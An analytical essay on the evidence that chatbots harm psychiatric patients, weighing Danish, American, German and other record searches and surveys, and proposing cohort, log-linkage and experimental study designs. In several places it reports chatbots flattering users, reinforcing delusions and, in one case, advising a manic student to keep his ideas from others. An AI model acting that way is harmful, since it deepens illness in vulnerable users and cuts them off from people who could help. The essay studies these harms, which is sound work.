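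Østergaard's claim is sound if it means that anyone who is, or recently was, psychotic or manic should be careful with long personal conversations with a chatbot, and that staff should ask about this use. Both the mechanism and the cases concern that situation. The notes and experiments provide no evidence that a man with stable schizophrenia takes a meaningful risk when he asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter to his landlord, so the claim is too broad if it covers every use by everyone with a severe diagnosis.

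Østergaard goes further and concludes that letting companies decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough is "simply too risky". The Aarhus notes add little to that argument, because they can't show which replies did harm or whether a safer product would have prevented it. The comparison by Nicholls and colleagues is more relevant. It included Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, which came out within four weeks of each other in late 2025. Replies from two of them questioned Lee's delusion, while replies from the other two helped him build on it. Safer behaviour was evidently possible by then, but not every company's model showed it.

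## What the counts say about how common harm is

In the Aarhus search, 126 of nearly 54,000 patients (0.23 per cent) had notes that mention a chatbot. The 38 with potentially harmful consequences are 0.07 per cent of all patients but 30 per cent of the 126, so harm from chatbots looks negligible or alarming depending on which percentage a writer uses.

The Aarhus researchers counted patients in whose notes staff had typed a certain word, so none of these fractions is a prevalence. A prevalence is the share of a defined group that has a condition at or during a stated time. To measure the prevalence of harm among the region's psychiatric patients, the researchers would have had to examine all of them or a random sample, and to measure it among chatbot users, they would first have had to identify the users. The 54,000 also include people whose treatment ended before ChatGPT existed. As Petrova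 writes, the rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients remains unknown.

### From a conversation to a count

A patient is counted among the 38 only if they use a chatbot and mention it to staff, a clinician writes it down, the search words match the note, and the two readers judge the use potentially harmful.

The losses at each step compound. Suppose that chatbots harmed 1,000 patients and that 300 of them mentioned the chatbot to staff. If clinicians wrote down half of these remarks, 150 patients would have a note. If the search matched 80 per cent of those, 120 would remain, and if the readers recognised the harm in three-quarters of them, the final count would be 90. In this invented example, the count misses 91 per cent of the cases, although no single step loses more than 70 per cent.

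The biggest losses probably came before the researchers began their work, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and a note usually depended on the patient bringing the subject up. Even in August 2026, *The Parallel Consultation* reported that asking about AI use was not yet standard when a patient enters treatment, and it found no validated screening question. When a patient did mention ChatGPT, the clinician still had to think the remark worth recording. The narrow word list then missed some of the notes that did exist.

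### How 2 per cent can look like 30

Clinicians do not choose at random which users to write about, so the figure of 30 per cent may not be the share of all users who were harmed. It seems more useful than the other figures because it looks like that share.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients who use chatbots, the chatbots harm 2 per cent, or 200. Staff record the chatbot use of 20 per cent of the harmed patients, which is 40 people, but of only 1 per cent of the other 9,800, which is 98. A search of the notes would find 138 users, of whom 40, or 29 per cent, were harmed. That is close to the Aarhus result of 38 out of 126, even though chatbots harmed only 2 per cent of all users in this example.

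The example is invented, but staff do have much less reason to record uneventful use.

The size of the distortion follows from a simple rule. If staff are *k* times as likely to record a harmed user as an unharmed one, the odds of harm among recorded users are *k* times the odds among all users. In Aarhus the recorded odds are 38 to 88, or 0.43. Dividing by *k* and turning the odds back into a percentage gives the share of users whom chatbots would have had to harm to produce the Aarhus result:

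| How much likelier staff are to record a harmed user (*k*) | Share of all users harmed |
|---|---|
| Equally likely (1) | 30% |
| 5 times | 8% |
| 20 times | 2% |
| 50 times | 0.9% |

Nobody knows *k*. It could be below 1, because some harmed patients have reasons not to mention their chatbot use. ChatGPT advised the Danish student with mania to keep his ideas from people who did not understand him. If most harmed patients follow such advice while others talk freely about harmless uses, 30 per cent is too low. But *k* seems more likely to be well above 1, because serious symptoms lead to long interviews and admissions, which staff document at length. The table is also based on the assumptions that all 126 patients used chatbots and that chatbots harmed 38 of them, and neither is certain.

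### A clinic that asked

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of new adult patients at a psychotherapy clinic at the university hospital in Essen, Germany. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the clinic asked them directly, "have you used an AI chatbot to consult it about mental health?", giving ChatGPT as the example. Of the 812 patients who answered, 245 said yes. That is 30.1 per cent, about 130 times the Danish figure of 0.23 per cent.

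Asking probably accounts for much of this gap, but the two groups also differ in other ways. The Essen clinic began its survey about four months after the Danish records end, and chatbot use was growing fast. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 in a national American survey had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025, up from 13.1 per cent in the previous survey. The paper dates that survey to 2024, but the original report, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, gives February and March 2025, so the increase took only about nine months. The two surveys also worded their questions slightly differently. Many of the Danish notes date from 2023, when use must have been much lower.

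The patients were different too. People came to the Essen clinic for psychotherapy, and three-quarters of them had a diagnosis of depression. Only five had a psychotic disorder (two of them had consulted a chatbot), so the survey provides almost no information about people with schizophrenia. Of the patients under 30, 46 per cent had consulted a chatbot, compared with 10 per cent of those aged 60 or over. A service with older patients would therefore have a lower overall figure even if people of the same age were equally likely to use chatbots in both places.

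Still, there is little reason to think that psychotic symptoms keep people away from chatbots. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, analysed answers from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 recruited online in July 2025. Those who scored high on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk were no more or less likely than the others to have tried generative AI. Among those who had tried it, 22 per cent of the high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The participants were not hospital patients, however, and people with severe schizophrenia may well use chatbots less.

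The Essen question covered the patient's whole life, and a single consultation was enough for a yes. Of the 217 users who described their recent use, 69 had consulted a chatbot only once in the previous three months, which a nurse would be unlikely to write down. But the question was narrower than the Danish search in that it left out recipes, homework and job applications, all of which could produce a match in the Danish notes if someone recorded them.

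Another 236 patients at the clinic skipped the question. Diel and colleagues predicted from age, sex and diagnosis that 29.5 per cent of them were users, nearly the same as among those who answered. That prediction may be wrong if people skipped the question because they were embarrassed about the answer. If none of the 236 had used a chatbot, the true figure would be 23 per cent, and if all of them had, 46 per cent. Both are at least about a hundred times the Danish figure.

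Even if only 3 per cent of the Danish patients had used a chatbot by June 2025, a tenth of the Essen figure, that would be about 1,600 people. The notes would mention a chatbot for only one in thirteen of them.

The Essen survey can't show how common harm is. Of the 197 users who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had used a chatbot during one, and 82 of these had found it unhelpful, but an unhelpful answer may leave someone no worse off. However, 100 users described their experiences in their own words, and four of them mentioned counting calories or trying to lose weight, including one with bulimia. The Danish search of ten million notes found only five patients with eating disorders who used chatbots in this way.

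Questionnaires can also produce very high numbers. Buck and Maheux asked about delusion-like experiences with AI, such as having paranoid thoughts about it or using it to reinforce grandiose beliefs. Among users at elevated risk of psychosis, 13.3 to 30.7 per cent agreed, depending on the statement. In the Danish notes, worsened delusions appeared in 0.02 per cent of patients. But agreeing with a statement in an online survey does not mean someone has a delusion that a psychiatrist would recognise, and AI does not necessarily worsen the experiences that involve it. The true rate of chatbot-worsened delusions among people prone to psychosis could lie almost anywhere between these figures.

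### What patients don't tell

Diel and colleagues conclude that clinicians are unlikely to know about a patient's chatbot use unless they ask. Surveys on disclosure support this. In McBain and colleagues' sample of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3 per cent had told nobody, 28 per cent had told a friend, and 16.4 per cent had told a trusted adult, a category that included parents, teachers and physicians. Users who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were no more likely than others to have told anyone, although the sample was too small to rule out a considerable difference.

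The most relevant figure for the Danish notes comes from *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026), a Belgian survey of adults who used chatbots for such support. Of the 111 who were in psychological treatment at the time, 71 (64 per cent) had not told their therapist about it. The figure was 88 per cent among people who had finished treatment, but that is misleading. Many of them presumably no longer had a therapist to tell, since nearly three-quarters of the whole sample had used chatbots in this way for about six months or less.

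*Generative AI use before medical visits* reports an even higher number from Poland. Of 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit, 428 (82.5 per cent) said they had not told a physician. The researchers warn against reading this as a rate of concealment, because they did not confirm that the respondents had gone to the appointment. In the same survey, 72 per cent of all respondents thought doctors should ask about AI use, so patients may be silent mainly because nobody has asked.

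These surveys share a weakness as evidence about the 38 patients. The researchers asked about using chatbots for advice or support, or to prepare for a doctor's visit. A man who believes that ChatGPT passes him messages from an intelligence agency isn't looking for advice, and might truthfully answer no. He might also tell the ward nurses about the messages, or tell no one because he thinks the nurses work for the agency.

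*The Parallel Consultation* cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 77 per cent of 1,200 psychologists had treated patients who used AI for mental health support. Many patients could still not mention their AI use, because a psychologist with fifty patients needs to hear about it from only one of them to answer yes.

### Two hospitals and a company

The Aarhus and Vanderbilt searches produced similar rates for psychosis. The Aarhus search found 11 patients with worsened delusions among nearly 54,000, or about 2.0 per 10,000. The Vanderbilt search found 28 patients with AI psychosis among 215,712, or 1.3 per 10,000. With so few cases, chance alone could explain the difference. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 1.0 to 3.6 per 10,000 for Aarhus and 0.9 to 1.9 for Vanderbilt.

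The similarity between the two rates does not make either more credible, because each came from a different series of search and selection steps. Vanderbilt's longer period and wider word list should raise its rate, while having far fewer records per patient should lower it. The groups also do not match exactly. Seven of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, while the Danish researchers reported worsened mania separately from worsened delusions.

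The Vanderbilt rate also has an odd denominator. Bergson and colleagues describe the rate as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but they applied that condition only to the 28 patients in the numerator, not to the 215,712 in the denominator. If, hypothetically, one in twenty of the 215,712 had a psychotic disorder, the rate among those patients would be 26 per 10,000, twenty times as high.

Cases also seem to turn up unevenly. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a Becker's Behavioral Health summary of a *New York Times* report, mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist with seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number the search found in the whole medical centre over more than three years. The psychologist may specialise in psychosis, or clinicians who ask about chatbots may find more cases. The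 same article describes a forensic psychiatrist in California who had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies and judged that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two. That is nearly 700 per 10,000, a rate that clearly does not apply to psychiatric patients in general.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. By coincidence, 38 out of 54,000 is also 0.07 per cent. Bergson and colleagues write that their own estimate, 0.013 per cent, "converges" with OpenAI's, but the two differ by a factor of about five and measure different things.

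| | Aarhus | Vanderbilt | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.07% | 0.013% | 0.07% |
| Share of whom | Psychiatric patients | Patients receiving mental health care | Active ChatGPT users |
| Period | 34 months | 40 months | One week |
| What counts | Notes that suggest harm of any kind | Notes that suggest worsened psychosis | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania |

OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07 per cent covers users who show signs of illness, whatever the cause. It can include a woman who has heard voices for ten years and describes them to ChatGPT, even if the reply is sensible and she comes to no harm. It may miss a man whom ChatGPT gradually talks into a delusion if his messages sound calm. The yearly share also depends on whether the same people show signs every week. If they do, it is still about 0.07 per cent, but if different people do each week, it could approach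 3.6 per cent of a stable group of users.

Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, cites the percentage alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had claimed, which implies about 560,000 people a week. This estimate depends heavily on how often the detection system is wrong. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

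If 0.07 per cent is the share of users OpenAI's system flags, at least half of those flags can be correct only if the system wrongly flags no more than about one in 2,900 of the users it should not flag. OpenAI does not give the system's precision or recall in the post, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

### Why the number of notes rose

Aarhus University reports a clear increase over time in entries about potentially harmful chatbot use. Some of the increase was inevitable, because the records begin before the release of ChatGPT. The rest could have come from more patients using chatbots, a larger share of users coming to harm, more patients mentioning their use, or staff recording it more often. These factors multiply, so if the number of users triples, patients become one and a half times as likely to mention chatbots, and staff become twice as likely to record it, the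 number of entries rises ninefold with no change in the risk to each user.

Growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase, and Østergaard welcomes it because it brings more cases to light. In University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*, a specialist named Taylor had not yet treated anyone whose psychosis was triggered by a chatbot, but had heard of such cases and had started asking patients about chatbots. When many clinicians ask, notes about chatbots become more common even if patients behave no differently. This effect was probably stronger at Vanderbilt, where staff were already on the alert.

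Even if the increase in Denmark came from wider use rather than more dangerous chatbots, it could still reflect a growing problem. If chatbots harm a fixed share of their users, three times as many users means three times as many harmed patients.

As with the Vanderbilt cases, the dates of the harmless notes would make the trend easier to interpret. But matching notes averaged fewer than six a month after ChatGPT's release, so the harmful share would vary widely by chance. It could also rise because staff had learned to listen for harm in particular.

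### Is 38 the tip of the iceberg?

Østergaard calls the cases in the study "the tip of the iceberg" and thinks far more have probably gone undetected. Many chatbot *users* almost certainly did go undetected. Missed cases would make the harm count of 38 too low, but counting patients whose chatbot use did not actually make them worse would make it too high.

The two errors fit into one formula:

patients truly harmed = 38 × (share of the 38 truly harmed) / (share of all harmed patients that the count includes)

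Nobody knows either share, but a few possible values show how much depends on them:

| Share of the 38 truly harmed | Count includes 50% of harmed patients | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76 | 380 | 1,900 |
| 50% | 38 | 190 | 950 |
| 10% | 8 | 38 | 190 |

The count of 38 is too low if the share of all harmed patients it includes is smaller than the share of the 38 whom chatbots really harmed. The Belgian survey suggests that about a third of patients in treatment tell their therapist about chatbot use. If staff write down half of what they hear, and the search and the readers together find 80 per cent of that, the count includes about 14 per cent of harmed patients. It is then too low if chatbots really harmed at least six of the 38. On these assumptions, Østergaard is probably right that there are more cases. However, severely ill patients may be easier to find than the survey implies,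 because relatives talk to staff and admissions produce many notes.

The iceberg image is a less reliable guide to what the missing cases look like. A patient who arrives at the emergency department talking about messages from ChatGPT is likely to get a note, while one who sleeps an hour less because of late-night chats is not. The undetected cases are therefore probably milder on average, and it would be wrong to multiply the eleven patients with worsened delusions by ten and expect 110 like them. The number of undetected cases may also be small. The notes are compatible with both ends of the table's range, from 8 harmed patients to 1,900, or from 0.01 to 3.5 per cent of everyone the service treated.

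## Study designs that could measure cause and frequency

The Aarhus notes don't establish cause or frequency because staff wrote about chatbots only when the subject came up, and seldom recorded whether the chatbot use or the symptoms began first. A better study has to collect that information deliberately, and the cheapest way to start is to ask every patient about chatbot use.

### Asking everyone

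Bergson and colleagues conclude from their Vanderbilt search that routine assessment of AI use in psychiatric care "appears warranted". A clinician who doesn't ask is "flying blind with respect to a pretty important clinical variable", as the social worker Shaddy Saba puts it in Mills Rodrigo's *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026). A few standard questions at each assessment would cover most of what the Danish notes lack:

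| Question | What the answer adds |
|---|---|
| How much do you sleep, and how often do you see other people? | A measure of two likely routes to harm, for users and non-users alike |
| Which chatbots do you use, if any? | Products that a word search would miss |
| What do you use them for? | The difference between recipes and nightly talks about surveillance |
| How many hours a day, in how many conversations? | The amount of use |
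| Has that changed in the past month? | A rough date to compare with the first symptoms |

Studies should ask about the number of conversations separately from their length. In Buck and Maheux's survey of young Americans, 18 per cent of the users at elevated risk of psychosis started six or more conversations a day, compared with 9.5 per cent of the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often their sessions lasted more than half an hour, so a form that asked only about session length would have missed this difference.

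The questions should also cover every kind of use, whereas the German clinic asked only about mental health advice. Etienne Brisson runs the Human Line Project, a support group that has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional episodes linked to AI. He told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5 per cent of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy.

Staff should ask about sleep and contacts before they mention chatbots. To answer "Has ChatGPT affected your sleep?", patients have to judge cause, and those who don't use ChatGPT can't answer. The patient's opinion about cause is still useful, but staff can ask for it at the end.

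Asking every patient about chatbot use would show how many say they use them, which is needed to calculate how often users get worse. The Danish records can't provide this number, because a patient without a chatbot note may be a non-user or a heavy user who was never asked. Suppose a clinic asks 1,000 patients, and 300 say they use chatbots, 650 say they don't and 50 decline to answer. If 30 of the users then get worse, the rate is 10 per cent. Some of them would have got worse anyway, so the clinic can compare this rate with the rate among the 650 non-users.

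Asking everyone about chatbot use will also make the number of patients with recorded use jump in the month the form arrives. Anyone studying trends has to know that date to avoid mistaking the jump for a real rise in chatbot use. The recorded share of users with harm should fall at the same time, because the records will now include more harmless use. In the earlier invented group of 10,000 users, selective notes recorded 138 users, of whom 40, or 29 per cent, were harmed. If nine in ten users answered the form truthfully, it would record 9,000 users, of whom 180, or 2 per cent, were harmed.

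Some patients will still deny their use or misjudge its effects. In the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, relatives and friends mentioned social isolation more often than the affected people did, by 54 percentage points, and loss of insight more often by 38 points. The two groups were mostly describing different people, and relatives may write in about worse cases, but it makes sense to ask a relative too if the patient agrees.

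Spending two minutes questioning each of the roughly 32,000 patients the Central Denmark Region treats in a year would take about 1,070 hours of staff time per round. A computer could count the answers without anyone choosing search words.

### Following patients forward

A cohort study follows a group of people over time and compares those who had an exposure with those who did not. Here, researchers would record chatbot use while patients are stable, then see who relapses. Because the use is recorded first, a relapse can't influence how patients or staff describe it.

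The outcome should require as little judgement as possible to measure. A psychiatrist who has just read "six hours a day with ChatGPT" may blame the chatbot for any deterioration, but the date of an admission or a new prescription is less open to this bias.

The number of people a study needs depends on how common the outcome is. If 20 per cent of light users and 30 per cent of heavy users relapsed within a year, a study would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A regional psychiatric service could recruit that many. First psychoses among healthy people are much rarer. If chatbots raised the yearly risk from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, each group would need about 23,500 people.

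Studies that follow people over time often lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 of them, or 37 per cent, completed the second survey. If 20 participants had become psychotic in the meantime and none of them had replied, the second survey would not have recorded any of those cases. This would be less of a problem in a Danish hospital cohort, because patients who ignore a questionnaire still appear in the records when they are admitted.

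The Character.AI study also shows why the order of measurements matters. Heavy use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The two were associated only indirectly, through use at follow-up, which Zhang and colleagues measured in the same survey as well-being. So long chats may have made people less happy, or unhappy people may have sought out the chatbot. Heavy users also spent less time with other people, but Zhang and colleagues measured that in the second survey too.

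Even in a study with perfect follow-up, heavy users may be lonelier or sleep worse for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

### Comparing each patient with themselves

A study could control for many of the differences between patients by comparing each patient's weeks of heavy chatbot use with the same patient's weeks of light use. The patient's genes, childhood and long-standing diagnosis are the same in both.

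Suppose 50 patients each have two high-use weeks and six low-use weeks. Together they have 12 relapses in 100 high-use weeks and 18 in 300 low-use weeks. (Real relapses would be much rarer.) The rate ratio is

(12 / 100) / (18 / 300) = 0.12 / 0.06 = 2

so relapses are twice as frequent in high-use weeks. With only 30 relapses, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just under 1 to about 4.2, which means that chance could still explain the result. Four times as many patients with the same rates would narrow it to between 1.4 and 2.9.

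But a larger study would not remove the problem of reverse causation. Suppose that chatbots have no effect at all, and that the patients' ordinary habits would have given 95 high-use weeks with 7 relapses and 305 low-use weeks with 23. The relapse rate is then about 7.5 per cent in both. In five of those 23 relapse weeks, however, the patient's first symptoms are sleeplessness and racing thoughts, and the patient spends the nights before the relapse talking to ChatGPT. Those five weeks now count as high-use weeks:

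| | Relapses in high-use weeks | Relapses in low-use weeks | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary habits only | 7 in 95 | 23 in 305 | 1.0 |
| Early symptoms raise use in five weeks | 12 in 100 | 18 in 300 | 2.0 |

Five weeks out of 400 are enough to produce the whole effect.

Researchers can reduce this error by comparing relapses with chatbot use some weeks earlier, before the first symptoms, but it is hard to know how far back to go. The Danish student's family noticed a change in him about eight weeks before his admission, so a gap of two weeks would have been too short. A gap of three months would miss any harm that builds up over a few sleepless nights. Daily sleep data from a watch could help date the first symptoms, although the student's watch showed fairly normal sleep for most of the period.

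A before-and-after comparison also fails if something else changes around the time use begins. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares Reddit users' posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned using an AI companion. A break-up could both lead someone to start using a companion and change their mood. Users may also first mention a companion months after they start using it.

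Changes that companies make to their chatbots are more useful, because they reach users regardless of how those users feel that week. In April 2025, OpenAI released the overly flattering GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. Morrin and colleagues found that, among the 86 accounts that gave a date, the onset of harm was concentrated between April and September 2025. This timing is consistent with the changes causing harm, but the support group began collecting these accounts in August 2025, when people remembered recent episodes best. A hospital that had already been asking every patient about chatbot use could have compared relapses among ChatGPT users before and after April, using non-users to account for anything else that changed that spring.

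### Linking conversations to medical records

Questionnaires depend on memory, while a chat log records what was written and usually when. By linking the log to a medical record, researchers can see whether a patient first wrote about being followed before or after the chatbot brought it up, and whether each came before or after a missed prescription or an admission.

Logs can also show patterns that aren't visible in any single exchange. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a colleague's patient who asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day, much like the Danish patients with compulsions. A nurse might write only that she "asks ChatGPT about her health" and leave out how often she does it.

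*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind so far. It collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 volunteers, who also filled in a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms held 14.2 per cent of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7 per cent for the others. But the questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, while the histories could reach back much further, so the study can't show whether late-night chats preceded the low mood. Researchers would need to measure symptoms repeatedly to find that out.

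Researchers can study the order of messages within a log. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses the logs Moore and colleagues collected from 19 users to test whether delusional messages from the chatbot make delusional messages from the user more likely, and vice versa. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user, which is good evidence of a feedback loop in the text. However, the sample contains only people who reported harm and whose logs showed delusions, so it can't show how often such loops occur or how often they lead to illness.

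Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses for these users, and many of the logs did not include everything a person had written to chatbots. UCSF and Stanford University have planned a study that should have better diagnostic information. The teams will compare patients' logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The UCSF group includes the clinicians who treated the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother.

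López González said the study was due to launch later in the year. By autumn 2026, UCSF Magazine reported that the researchers were inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to send in their logs. Neither article gives results or the number of participants.

The UCSF and Stanford researchers could compare each patient's healthy and ill periods, because one person's chat log can cover both. They will have more trouble measuring frequency, because patients who believe that ChatGPT is watching them or who are ashamed of what they wrote may refuse to share their chats. The study would be more informative if the researchers reported how many patients they invited, how many used chatbots and how many agreed.

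Sarma hopes to find signs in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. The depression study gives some reason for doubt. Only 34 per cent of the people its best language-based program flagged had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 25 per cent of all participants. Signs of psychosis may be easier to detect, but Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people may write similar words in very different states, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

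### Østergaard's three tracks

Østergaard co-wrote that article. His own earlier proposal, which Aarhus University published in a statement, consisted of case reports, interviews and experiments.

With the patient's consent, clinicians would describe in the case reports how delusions arose or got worse alongside chatbot use, as in the reports on the Danish student and the British man.

The interviews would explore how patients experienced such an episode and suggest mechanisms to test. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) is an example of this kind of research, though it studied people who used chatbots for emotional support, not psychiatric patients specifically. The researchers interviewed 18 users, and eight kept a diary of their chatbot conversations for four weeks. A diary entry written the same evening is less likely to be influenced by later events than an interview months after a breakdown.

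In the experiments, which Østergaard considers the most ambitious track, volunteers would talk to chatbots while researchers measured their thoughts, mood and brain activity. He says all three tracks are necessary and hopes to contribute to each.

None of these designs would show how common harm is, since case reports and interviews begin with people who have already been ill, and experiments take place outside ordinary life. The 2026 article adds a proposal that comes closer, in which clinicians would send in short reports of suspected cases, patients could donate their chats, and researchers would link both to admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Morrin and colleagues write that this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". But reports of suspected cases supply only the numerator, so researchers would still need to ask patients who seem well about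 their chatbot use to get the denominator.

### Experiments on chatbot behaviour

An experiment deals with confounding and reverse causation by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in everything else.

The safest experiments use simulated users instead of people. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes how researchers used an auditing method called SIM-VAIL to test nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations with invented users who had conditions such as psychosis, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Invented users can't become ill, so these tests can't directly measure whether chatbots cause illness.

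Researchers can measure changes in belief in experiments with volunteers. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants had to discover a hidden rule with an AI's help. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) isolates the effect of flattery more precisely. Some participants made a decision without a chatbot, some talked to one that behaved like an ordinary consumer product, and some talked to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. Any difference between the two chatbot groups should come from that instruction. But the conversations lasted at most four minutes, while the Danish student wrote to ChatGPT for months.

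Longer experiments are possible. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants talked to the companion app Replika or played word games, and both groups answered repeated surveys about loneliness and social life. For security, the researchers asked the Replika group not to reveal sensitive information, which was sensible but also discouraged the kind of conversation that worries psychiatrists most.

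An experiment could establish cause by assigning people with schizophrenia to either a flattering or a sceptical chatbot and comparing the number of psychotic episodes in each group. No ethics committee should allow this, because it would expose patients to something the researchers suspect of making them ill, without benefiting them. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised, low-risk experiments that compare different levels of sycophancy. These would be much easier to defend if they made a chatbot less flattering than usual rather than more.

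Researchers could apply the same principle to patients who already use chatbots heavily. Half could get help to stop at eleven in the evening, or a chatbot that questions unusual beliefs, while the other half continue as before with ordinary care. If the first group slept better and relapsed less often, that would be strong evidence that their earlier pattern of use had been harmful. Like the cohort, the trial would need about 290 patients in each group to detect a fall in relapses from 30 to 20 per cent. It would also need rules for intervening when someone gets worse, and a check on whether lonely patients lose a source of comfort.

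### Consent and privacy

The Vanderbilt researchers' ethics board waived individual patient consent for records that already existed. Chat logs differ because patients wrote them in private, often about matters they have told nobody, and because other people appear in them who never agreed to take part in research.

Removing names gives limited protection, because a friend could recognise the Danish student from the events in his uploaded diary alone. Morrin and colleagues recommend that researchers collect as little as possible, store identities separately and keep the data in secure systems with strict access. Sending chats to an outside model for analysis can create another risk. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their logs before a Google model labelled the messages, but a hospital could keep the chats in-house by running an open model, as with clinical notes.

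Acutely psychotic patients may not be able to judge what they are agreeing to, especially if the delusion is about the chatbot. The chat log usually still exists when they recover, so researchers can wait and ask for permission then. The Replika researchers also waited until the end to ask for permission to collect conversations, though their reason was that people who know someone will read their chats may write differently. Asking at the end lets participants decide knowing what they wrote, but they must be free to refuse without losing payment or care.

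Researchers who read logs while a study is under way also have a duty to act on what they find. If a patient describes a suicide plan, finding it months later is too late. Studies that collect conversations as they happen therefore need a clinician who can respond the same day, and researchers should tell participants before they join what will make that clinician contact them.
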